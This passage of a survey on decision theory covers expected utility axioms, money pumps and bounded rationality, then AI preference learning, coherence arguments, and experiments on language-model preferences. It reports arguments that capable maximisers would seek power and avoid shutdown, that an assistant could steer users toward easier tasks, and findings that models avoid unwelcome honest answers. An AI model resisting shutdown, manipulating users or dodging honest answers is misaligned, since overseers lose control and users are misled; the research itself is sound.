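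Rhoda has paid for something she could have had for free. If she had waited and then taken the certain million, she would have been better off whichever ticket came up.

Rhoda could avoid the fee by resolving in advance to take the million and keeping to the plan. But in step 2 she would have to choose an option that she by then considers much worse. Buchak instead accepts that a cautious person may sometimes rationally refuse free information, because it would lead her to take a gamble she doesn't now want. People do pay to restrict their later choices, for instance by putting savings where they can't touch them. But they usually do so because they expect to be tempted, whereas Rhoda's attitude to risk never changes. So the objection does show a disadvantage of violating independence, though it is small here, and someone who cares a great deal about security might think it worth accepting.

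Thoma and the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg raised a different problem in 2017. Anyone facing the Allais gambles also faces many other risks in life, so no option guarantees how well her life will go. If she applies Buchak's formula to her life as a whole, it may no longer recommend the Allais choices.

### Standards for limited minds

Even if the axioms are reasonable, people may be unable to follow all of them. Suppose outcomes differ in twenty yes-or-no features. There are then 2²⁰, or about a million, possible outcomes and about 550 billion pairs to rank. Someone who ranked one pair a second would need more than 17,000 years, so it seems unfair to call people irrational for not ranking every pair.

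In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people should often satisfice, which means setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it. More recent work on resource rationality makes this idea precise. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who set out the approach in 2020, evaluate methods of choosing rather than single choices. The best method is the one that maximises

expected utility of the resulting choices − expected cost of time and effort

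among the methods that the person's mind can carry out. For example, suppose that comparing every hotel in a city leads to choices worth 100 on average but costs 8 in effort, while taking the first one with good reviews leads to choices worth 95 and costs 1. The quick method is better, by 94 to 92, although it will sometimes lead to a worse hotel.

This approach changes how we should judge some violations. A person with a good method may occasionally choose inconsistently, and a method that prevented this might take more time and effort than it was worth. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues used the idea to explain anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to the number they start from. If people adjust their estimate step by step and stop when further thought isn't worth the time, they should adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher and more when the penalty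 for errors is higher. Their experiments supported both predictions.

Without such predictions, almost any choice could be called rational by assuming afterwards that thinking harder would have taken too much effort. Resource rationality also works better for evaluating people's methods than for advising them, since people with limited capacity would need to spend effort finding the best method. It is less of a rival to expected utility theory than it may seem, because it uses expected utility to compare the methods. Limited capacity can excuse particular violations of expected utility theory without showing that a different theory should define a good choice.

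Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, goes further and changes the requirements themselves. He thinks the standard theory is essentially right for someone who has reached a judgement on everything relevant and worked out all the implications, but people are rarely in that position. He objects that the theory is unrealistic, and he also denies that rationality requires us to have opinions about everything. He therefore wants "a normative theory of rationality for the bounded", an account of how people with limited time and skills ought to choose rather than how they do.

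The decision about living on a boat shows the difficulty. Suppose the owner can't put a single number on the chance that the boat is seaworthy, but thinks it lies between 30% and 60%. Living on the boat has an expected utility of 74 at 30% and 128 at 60%, while staying at home is worth 100. The theory gives no recommendation until she settles on a probability. She could pick one, or she could use a different rule, such as choosing the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, which would keep her at home. Bradley compares these two approaches, with particular attention to when caution is reasonable.

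He still requires incomplete preferences to be coherently extendable, meaning that the person could fill in the gaps without contradicting the preferences she already has. The person who can't rank the jobs in Oslo and Lisbon meets this requirement, because she could place Lisbon above both versions of the Oslo job, below both or between them. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea does not, because no ranking contains all three preferences. The requirement gives a principled reason to treat findings of incompleteness differently from findings of circular preferences.

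### What a representation theorem can justify

If the axioms are to remain a standard for everyone, they need support that doesn't depend on how many people accept them. The representation theorems don't seem to provide it. They show that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms maximises expected utility, but the argument from there to the conclusion that we ought to maximise expected utility has as a premise that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms.

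Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, point out that the theorem doesn't supply the middle step, because it proves only that we can represent such a person as maximising expected utility, not that she does. We can also represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. In another of their examples, Jones wants nothing more than to drink the glass of whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. If the rest of his behaviour fits, he satisfies the axioms and we can represent him as a puritan who maximises expected utility, even though he acts against what he most wants.

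Jones's case shows that "maximise expected utility" is ambiguous. Buchak's survey chapter *Decision Theory* distinguishes between maximising the expectation of the utility function you have and maximising the expectation of some utility function or other. Obeying the axioms guarantees only the second. Jones does the second but not the first, which is the sense that would be useful as advice.

A defender could close the gap by claiming that the utilities in the theorem describe what people really want. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is a psychological claim with little evidence behind it. People's desires affect their emotions, habits and attention as well as their preferences, so it would be surprising if their preferences alone determined what they want. The defender could instead side with the constructivists and define utility as whatever the theorem assigns, but then the advice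 to maximise expected utility is empty, because anyone with utilities already follows it.

The remaining option is to conclude only that we ought to choose as if we were maximising expected utility. Okasha's normative reading, on which utilities merely represent preferences, is an example. Meacham and Weisberg think this makes the theorem nearly useless, because the conclusion adds little to the starting assumption that our preferences should satisfy the axioms. That is slightly too harsh, since someone who accepts the axioms can learn from the theorem what else she is committed to. But the theorem doesn't help someone who doubts the axioms. The Allais chooser rejects independence, and a proof that assumes independence can't show her that she is wrong.

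### Money pumps

Coherence arguments try to show that anyone who violates an axiom will act in ways that are bad by her own standards. The best-known ones use money pumps, which are series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave her worse off for certain. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap her drink for one she prefers. If she starts with juice, she will pay a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for juice, which leaves her with the drink she started with and three pence less.

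People usually notice when inconsistent preferences lose them money. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded repeatedly with people who reversed their preferences between bets, taking a little money from them each time. After a few rounds, the reversals became much rarer. This suggests that people regard these losses as a reason to change their behaviour. It doesn't show that they had a consistent ranking all along, since they could have learned to avoid the losses by stating different prices.

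The argument is harder to make against incomplete preferences. Let A be the Oslo job with the £500 raise, A-minus the same job without it, and B the Lisbon job. The person prefers A to A-minus, but can't compare B with either.

1. She has A and may swap it for B. She has no preference between them, so she may accept.
2. She now has B and may swap it for A-minus. Again she has no preference, so she may accept.

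If the job seeker accepts both swaps, she ends up with A-minus when she could have kept A. But she could just as reasonably have refused either swap, unlike the tea drinker, who prefers each new drink to the last.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends completeness against this reply. He thinks it is bad enough if each swap is rationally permissible, since a person could then lose £500 for nothing without making an irrational choice. His argument relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from that point. By the second swap, A is no longer available, so having turned it down earlier can't make it irrational for her to take A-minus.

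This principle has some merit. Two people might both have the Lisbon offer and the same preferences, and both be able to move to the Oslo job without the raise. One of them turned down the better-paid version last week, and the other never heard of that offer. Since their prospects are now the same, it seems odd that rationality should forbid only one of them to move.

In 2023, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen replied that the person can avoid this loss with a simple policy of never taking an option worse than one she turned down earlier. She may still swap A for B, but because she has then turned down A, she must refuse A-minus and keep the Lisbon job. She doesn't prefer A to B, so by her own preferences she has lost nothing. Petersen developed a formal version of the policy for agents who know which options lie ahead, and proved that it keeps them from following a plan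 when they prefer another available plan.

This policy violates decision-tree separability, because what the person may do depends on what she has turned down. Gustafsson's argument therefore works only against someone who already accepts that principle, and a person with incomplete preferences has a good reason not to. Ignoring what she turned down could cost her £500, while remembering it takes little effort. The two people with the Lisbon offer then seem less odd, because only one of them would be completing a series of choices that wasted a raise.

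The policy has drawbacks. It depends on memory, so someone who forgets the better offer is still at risk. It also makes her behave more and more like someone with complete preferences, because once she has turned down A for B, she treats A-minus as if it were worse than B. But her preferences didn't determine that ranking in advance, since keeping the Oslo job with the raise would have been just as rational.

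A similar policy might also protect the tea drinker from the money pump, since she could refuse any drink that she likes less than one she gave up. But if someone offers her tea, coffee and juice together, she would rather have a different drink whichever one she takes, because she prefers juice to tea, tea to coffee and coffee to juice. The job seeker doesn't have this problem, because she can choose a maximal option, one to which she prefers no other, from any finite set of jobs as long as her preferences don't go in a circle. So the 40% of people who told Nielsen and Rigotti that they couldn't rank some gambles weren't irrational just for that.

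## Expected utility as a model and standard for artificial agents

Researchers in artificial intelligence use expected utility theory in two ways. They use it to model people, so that a system can learn what people want by observing their choices. They also use it as a standard for the system itself, by which it should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Findings about how people choose are directly relevant to the first use but less clearly relevant to the second.

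The first use is common in research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers and found that most of them don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. They trace this practice to revealed preference theory. They found the papers by searching for work that cited four influential ones, some of which helped popularise training on human preferences, so the sample may overstate how common the practice is.

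### Learning preferences from choices

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare pairs of answers. A program then looks for scores, called rewards, that would explain their choices, and developers train the model to produce answers with high rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program looks for rewards that would explain people's behaviour, such as how they drive.

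Both methods need a rule that connects utilities to choices and allows for mistakes. The usual one is the Boltzmann rule, which makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). With only two options, A and B, this becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [expected utility of A − expected utility of B]))

A higher β means fewer mistakes. When β is 1 and two options differ in utility by 1, a person chooses the better one 73% of the time.

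The rule is easy to compute, but it gives odd results when options are similar. Suppose someone is equally likely to choose a job in Lisbon or one in Oslo, and then receives a second Oslo offer almost identical to the first. The rule gives each of the three offers a probability of one third, so her chance of choosing Lisbon falls from 50% to 33%. More plausibly, she would still choose Lisbon about half the time and split the other half between the two Oslo jobs.

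A more serious problem is that the rule treats mistakes as random, but people repeat many of theirs. In the preference reversal experiments, many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. A system that learned from their choices would infer that they preferred the safe bet, while one that learned from their prices would infer that they preferred the long shot. More data of the same kind would make each system more confident without resolving the conflict.

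### Several explanations for the same choices

Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time. At least three combinations of utilities and β predict this:

| Utility of tea minus utility of coffee | β | Predicted share of choices for tea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% |
| −1 | −1 | 73% |

The first two rows describe the same preference in different units, which is harmless as long as the system serves only one person. If it has to compare people, it can't distinguish one person from another who cares half as much but chooses twice as carefully. The third row describes someone who prefers coffee but tends to choose what she likes less. Watching her choose again won't show which row is correct, because the prediction depends only on β multiplied by the utility gap.

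We could exclude the third row by assuming that β is positive, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is much more general. They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is.

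For example, Anna leaves for work at 8:40 every day and often arrives late. Each of these explanations fits what she does:

| What Anna wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To arrive on time | She plans sensibly but underestimates the traffic |
| Nothing | She leaves at 8:40 whatever she wants |
| To leave at 8:40 | She always does what she most wants |
| Not to leave at 8:40 | She always does what she least wants |

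Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so the difficulty isn't a shortage of data.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and they reason as follows:

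1. Any explanation of Anna's behaviour lets us work out that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. The last three explanations in the table add almost nothing to that description, so they are among the shortest possible.
3. The sensible explanation has to include many details about her biases. For people in general, these would include why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. So the sensible explanation is probably longer.
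4. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length. So it is about equally simple to suppose that Anna wants to be late and is bad at it in exactly the corresponding way.

The third step is a conjecture. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which any chosen explanation is short. But the fourth step alone is enough to cause trouble, because a system that accepted the reversed explanation would try to make Anna late.

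*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two theories of gravity that make the same predictions. A physicist can use either theory, but an assistant's choice of explanation matters, because explanations that predict the same actions from Anna may differ on what would help her. According to a theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, however the assistant acts, there is some reward function on which its shortfall from the best result is at least half the largest possible, so the assistant has no safe course unless something rules that reward function out.

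### What has to be assumed

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the system needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since we judge each other's aims every day and often agree. But we don't always agree, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite Slovic and Tversky's experiment on the Allais problems as an example.

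We could ask Anna whether she wants to arrive on time. But her answer is also behaviour, so we have to assume that she usually means what she says. This assumption is sensible, but her behaviour cannot establish it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that people may not report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can influence their answers.

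Researchers have proposed several ways to build in suitable assumptions. One is to correct for a list of known biases, but the list may be incomplete. Another is to have the system learn people's biases and preferences together, starting by assuming that people follow something close to the Boltzmann rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume resource rationality, meaning that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. If a woman walks to a bakery and finds it closed, the system would infer that she wanted bread and hadn't thought it worth checking the opening hours. It would also give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought.

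Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this may avoid the problem of the reversed explanation, because someone who reliably does what she least wants isn't using her resources sensibly. This is the most promising of the proposals, since it explains many mistakes with one principle. But it is a normative assumption, and the evidence can't confirm it without some independent idea of what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann also doubted that anyone could apply it in practice. Their doubts were partly about a version in which our biases were the best use of limited thought in the environments where we evolved, which treats human goals as roughly equivalent to reproductive success.

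Even with the right assumptions about mistakes, a reward function may be the wrong way to represent what someone wants. Usually, the reward for an action depends only on the current state, and rewards are added up over time. Such a function can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what the person said earlier. A programmer can add the promise to the state, but then has to anticipate everything in the past that might matter. A utility function over whole histories avoids this problem but makes inference harder, because any behaviour fits a function that assigns one to what the person did and zero to every other history. Neither kind of function can represent someone who can't rank two options, though a system could use several utilities, or a range of them, instead of a single number.

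Preferences may also change while the system is learning them. Franklin and colleagues give the example of websites that recommend songs or news based on users' past clicks, and so affect what users come to like and click on next. A system rewarded for satisfying people's preferences could therefore succeed by making those preferences easier to satisfy. To judge whether a change is acceptable, Franklin and colleagues would consider people's preferences about their own preferences, which resemble Sen's rankings of rankings, and their preferences about how their preferences are formed.

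*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) cites Sen in a broader criticism. If someone puts her career before her relationships, a record of her choices looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Economists can exclude some choices, such as those made under the influence of an addiction, but deciding which to exclude requires a judgement from outside the theory. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would represent people's reasons as well as their rankings. They acknowledge that these models are still mostly theoretical and that few people have implemented them, so for now their criticism is more convincing than their proposal.

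### Why capable agents might maximise expected utility

An engineer can deliberately write a program that maximises expected utility, for example to place bets. Some researchers make the more ambitious claim that any sufficiently capable agent will behave as if it maximised expected utility, even if nobody designed it to. Stephen Omohundro argued for this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on Arbital. The usual argument, known as a coherence argument, is that an agent that violates the axioms is open to money pumps, and a capable agent wouldn't let anyone take its resources for nothing.

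This is a prediction about what agents will do, not what they ought to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report why it matters for safety: researchers have shown that maximisers with a wide range of utility functions would seek power over their environment and avoid being shut down. If every capable agent is a maximiser, the only way to make one safe is to give it the right utility function.

The argument also works without a dishonest trader. Suppose an AI system manages safety spending for a government and wants to save as many lives as possible. It spends $500,000 on road barriers that save one life, but rejects a vaccination programme that would save one life for every $50,000. Moving the money from barriers to vaccines would save ten lives instead of one, so the system is wasting lives by its own standard. To avoid all such waste, it has to put the same dollar value on a life in every decision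 and, when results are uncertain, count a 10% chance of saving ten lives as much as one life saved for certain.

Developers of such a system will try to remove its wasteful behaviour, customers will choose less wasteful competitors, and AI systems may help to design better ones. If these pressures continue for long enough, we should expect systems whose trade-offs are close to consistent. Yudkowsky has also suggested a more modest version, in which an advanced system may not be perfectly coherent but people will rarely be able to find its mistakes. That would be almost as useful as perfect coherence for predicting how the system deals with people.

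### Is coherence worth the cost?

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales examines the argument that we can predict how AI will behave. As set out in Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper, the argument has three premises, all of which Bales rejects: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility.

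The second claim fails because nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents who violate the continuity axiom. Such an agent may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, a penny to avoid a 1% risk, and a penny to avoid a risk of one in a billion. It avoids a risk each time it pays, so it doesn't face a certain loss, though the payments may seem excessive. A system that gave infinite weight to some outcome might behave like this and still be very capable. Bales thinks a defender could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption or do without it.

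Bales disputes the first claim, arguing that immunity to money pumps is less useful than it seems. An agent that is vulnerable to a money pump loses nothing unless someone knows its preferences, has the goods to trade and wants to exploit it. Someone like that would have other methods, which work even on agents that satisfy the axioms. Fraudsters give people false information, and investors profit by knowing more than the other side.

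Making a system coherent also has drawbacks. Developers could instead spend the effort on making it better at finance, which might protect its money more effectively. A system that designs its own successor would face another problem. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a coherent successor could not share all three preferences. The successor might then pay to get A instead of C, although the original system prefers C.

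Bales points out that competition hasn't made companies fully coherent. Suppose the three members of a board rank options X, Y and Z as follows:

| Board member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Y | Z | X |
| Carol | Z | X | Y |

Suppose a three-member board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Many boards vote this way, and their companies survive. Either these cycles rarely do them much harm, or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

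These points work against the trader version of the argument, but less well against the one about wasted lives. The government's system loses nine lives even if nobody knows its preferences. A company's board also takes relatively few votes, while a system that makes millions of decisions could lose a great deal from small inconsistencies. But Bales's comparison of benefits and drawbacks still applies, because a capable agent has reason to remove waste only until the drawbacks of removing more outweigh the benefits. Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that the pressures push AI towards approximate coherence, especially in situations it meets often and where exploitation is a serious risk.

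### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Bales rejects the third claim, that we can predict what a maximiser will do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. The tea drinker who paid three pence to get her juice back could be maximising utility, despite her seemingly circular preferences, if she values coffee most at noon, tea most at one o'clock and juice most at two. A robot that never moves maximises a utility function that gives 1 to staying still and 0 to everything else.

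The last apple example raised the same problem. The claim that an agent will maximise expected utility rules out no behaviour unless we limit how finely we describe outcomes, and we need to know something about what the agent cares about to choose those limits.

A defender can accept this objection and add an assumption about the utility function. For instance, they might assume that utility depends only on how many lives the system saves, not on when or how it saves them. The theory then makes definite predictions, including that the system will spend money on vaccines before barriers. The results about seeking power also rely on assumptions about which utility functions are possible. So the theory may still be useful, but the objection shows that its predictions depend largely on the added assumption. To support that assumption, researchers would need evidence about how developers train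 AI systems and what goals the training produces. Bales suggests studying current training methods, or arguing that successful agents will tend to have simple utility functions.

### Choices that are too hard to compute

In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, the economist Modibo Camara (2021) asks whether any agent with limited time could maximise expected utility. Camara considers someone who has to make many decisions at once, such as which shares to buy. With 30 decisions and two options in each, there are about a billion combinations. Doubling the number of decisions to 60 raises this to about a billion billion.

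An agent can avoid this explosion by making each decision separately, but the result may be bad. In one of Camara's examples, a shopper can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. For each fruit, she must choose whether to receive it on heads or on tails, and the same coin toss applies to them all. For any single fruit, heads and tails are equally good, so she might choose heads every time and have a 50% chance of getting no fruit. If she considers the fruits together, she can guarantee that she gets some by choosing heads for one and tails for another.

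Camara calls a way of choosing tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the description of the options. The first theorem concerns agents that treat the decisions interchangeably, as an investor might who doesn't care which share a dollar comes from. If such an agent always maximises expected utility and its choices are tractable, its utility function must be a sum of separate parts, one for each decision:

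u(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)

This is very restrictive. An investor who cares only about total income would have to be indifferent to risk. One who dislikes risk can't always maximise expected utility in a reasonable time, however powerful her computer.

The theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Nobody has proved this, but 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed it in a 2018 poll that Camara cites.

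A second theorem extends the result to agents that don't treat the decisions interchangeably, such as a shopper for whom sunscreen and coats are different goods. It allows a limited number of interactions between decisions. Its proof needs a stronger assumption, a version of the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that is faster than any exponential one on large enough problems. The proof of Camara's second theorem therefore rests on a false assumption, though the theorem's conclusion may still be true.

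The refutation makes no practical difference to any real agent. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Camara's most important result for the standard of rationality is a trilemma, which rests on a different assumption that the new algorithms don't refute. For many objectives, an agent's choices can't have all three of these properties:

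- They are tractable.
- They maximise the expected value of some utility function, as the axioms require.
- They guarantee the agent at least some fixed fraction of the best result it could get.

If the agent gives up the second property, it can guarantee at least half of the best result in a reasonable time. So an agent can do better by its own standard if it violates the axioms, whereas according to the coherence argument, violating them makes it do worse.

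The results concern the hardest cases, which an agent may rarely meet. Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, replies with the example of a program that finds the best option within a minute in 99% of cases but would take a year in the rest. An agent could run the program for a minute and settle for something worse if it hasn't finished. This is sensible, but the agent isn't rational by the usual definition, which requires the best choice every time. The reply is fair, but someone who wants to predict this agent's behaviour will still do very well by assuming that it maximises expected utility.

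A defender of the standard can also apply it to programs instead of choices. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, distinguish perfect rationality, in which every action maximises expected utility, from bounded optimality, in which an agent achieves at least as much expected utility as any other agent could with the same computing resources. An agent that violates the axioms to save time may be optimal in the second sense. Expected utility is still the measure of success, as it is in resource rationality. But this defence gives up Omohundro and Yudkowsky's claim that a capable agent's choices must obey the axioms. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi add that bounded optimality is also often difficult to achieve.

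### If people obeyed the axioms

Suppose experimenters had found that everyone obeys the axioms perfectly. Some of these objections would disappear, while others would be unaffected:

| Objection | Would it still stand? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The Boltzmann rule mistakes people's biases for preferences | No | Experiments on systematic mistakes |
| A single utility function misrepresents people who can't rank some options | No | Evidence of incomplete preferences |
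| Choices alone don't determine preferences | Yes, but it would be easier to answer | A proof |
| Full coherence costs an agent more than it is worth | Yes | A comparison of costs and benefits |
| Any behaviour fits some utility function | Yes | Logic |
| Maximising is too hard to compute | Yes | Unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP |

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to rational people too, because an observer who sees only Anna's behaviour can't tell that she is rational. But if we had good reason to believe that everyone maximised expected utility, we could work out people's utilities from their choices between gambles, as with the traveller's holidays. Experiments, including those that support prospect theory, rule out this assumption.

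Most people violate independence in some problem, but this doesn't show that any program engineers build must do the same. It does show that an agent can be highly capable without being coherent, which counts against a close link between capability and coherence. Bales mentions evidence that many animals come closer to obeying the axioms than humans do. One possible reason is that agents with a more detailed picture of the world have more preferences to keep consistent. Language models are a special case because they learn from human writing and could pick up human inconsistencies from it, but only tests on the models can show whether they do.

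### Agents that are coherent only within a task

If capable agents don't have to be maximisers, developers can choose to build something else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose systems that are coherent within each task but have no preferences between tasks. They give two reasons, and only the first depends on findings about people. If people can't rank some careers or ways of life, a system with a complete ranking might steer them towards the ones it ranks higher. The second reason is safety, since a system with no preferences between tasks would have no motive to change its task.

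Many programs already work like this. A route planner searches for the shortest route and stops when it finds one or runs out of time. It can't act to keep itself running, because it has no representation of itself or of anyone who might switch it off. A general-purpose assistant, by contrast, moves between tasks and may have a lot of information about its users and itself.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why giving such an assistant a different reward function for each task fails. If the assistant maximises its total reward over time, it is coherent within each task, but it also ranks the tasks by the reward it expects from them. Suppose it expects a reward of 10 when a user asks for a summary and 3 when the user asks for a difficult proof. It then has a reason to persuade users to ask for summaries.

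In the proposed design, the assistant ranks two courses of events only if they involve the same tasks at the same times. It prefers writing a good summary to writing a bad one, but has no preference between writing a summary and attempting a proof. Being shut down counts as a change of task, so the assistant has no preference about being shut down either.

The assistant's lack of preference between the tasks has to persist when one of them is slightly improved, as the job seeker's did when Oslo offered £500 more. If the assistant were merely indifferent, a small bonus for summaries would give it a reason to seek them.

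The proposal relies on Thornley and Petersen's policy for avoiding money pumps. That policy makes an agent behave increasingly as if its preferences were complete, so the assistant may start to act as if it ranked some tasks above others. Whether this would bring back a motive to influence its users probably depends on how often the assistant itself can choose between tasks.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such a system on a large scale. Part of the difficulty is that standard reinforcement learning gives every course of events a total reward, and for any two totals, either they are equal or one is larger. Developers would need a way to train a system to act on the difference between 10 and 3 within a task but not between tasks, and to check that it still does so in situations the training didn't cover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim that incomplete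 preferences are the only safe design. A maximiser that is uncertain about its own utility function might also be safe, and developers might not need incomplete preferences if they limited powerful systems to narrow tasks.

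## Tests of whether language models have coherent preferences

Language models are convenient subjects for choice experiments because they can answer the same question thousands of times without remembering their earlier answers. Researchers have repeated much of the work on human choice with language models. Most researchers test whether a model's choices fit a ranking of the options, and some also test whether that ranking affects the model's other behaviour.

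### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which state of the world they would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. Because 500 descriptions make 124,750 possible pairs, a program picked the comparisons likely to be most informative. The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each option.

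They then fitted a random utility model in which each outcome's utility follows a bell curve with its own average μ and its own variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x, y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or 84% of the time. If utilities fitted to some of the choices also predict the rest, a single noisy ranking describes the choices well.

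The fit improved as models got larger. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of them. Larger models also followed expected utility theory more closely when choosing between gambles, in that the utility of a gamble was nearer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. This is evidence for the theory, although a small average error could hide large errors on a few gambles like those in the Allais problems. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

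Mazeika and colleagues could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, especially in larger models. As with value cells in monkeys, this doesn't show that this activity helps cause the model's choices. They nevertheless concluded that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense", and found some of those values disturbing. By their estimate, the OpenAI model GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

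The researchers inferred that figure from fitted curves rather than by asking GPT-4o to make the trade. For each country, they fitted U(N) = a × ln(N) + b, where N is a number of lives, and then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. Such exchange rates can exaggerate small differences in utility. If two countries have the same a, the rate between them is exp((difference in b) ÷ a). A difference of 0.23 gives a rate of about 1.3 when a is 1, but 10 when a is 0.1. So a model whose choices slightly favour one country and depend little on the number of lives will seem to value that country's people far more than another's.

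The evidence on completeness is weaker than the evidence on transitivity. Larger models gave more decisive answers, which Mazeika and colleagues interpreted as a form of completeness. But indifference also satisfies completeness, and forced choices can't show that a preference is missing. Combining answers from both orders of presenting the options also makes a model that always picks the first option seem indifferent.

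### Choosing a task and then doing it

Choosing between imaginary outcomes has no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked. Some choices were between questions people had posted on Quora, and others were between pieces of professional work. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two are much stronger than the models in the 2025 study.

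More capable models made fewer circular choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles. Part of the trend came from weak models that tended to choose options by their position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for questions, but only −0.25 and no longer significant for professional tasks. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models, because a circular preference is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if the worry is money pumps, but a model can become more consistent by losing its position bias without acquiring firmer values.

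Models also chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues argue that developers had no reason to train models to avoid tedious work, but the researchers had no access to the models from before they were trained as assistants.

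The paper compares its method to paying participants in economics experiments, but the comparison is imperfect. People want money, and we know this before the experiment, so paying them gives them a reason to answer honestly. Having to do a task gives a model a similar reason only if the model cares which task it does, and the experiment was meant to find out whether it does.

Another method tries to separate a model's preferences from its beliefs. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then infer how much weight the decision gives to each kind of mistake. For example, a model that recommends treatment whenever its stated probability of disease is above 20% acts as if missing the disease were four times as bad as treating a healthy person. Wang and colleagues report that this study found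 only moderate coherence.

### One ranking or several

A model that contradicts itself may have one ranking and make errors in applying it, or it may switch between rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tried to distinguish these two explanations. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, on four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

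If a model has one ranking and the noise is the same for every item, its choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues found violations larger than sampling error could explain for nearly every model and task. The violations remained when they looked at one wording and one order of presentation at a time.

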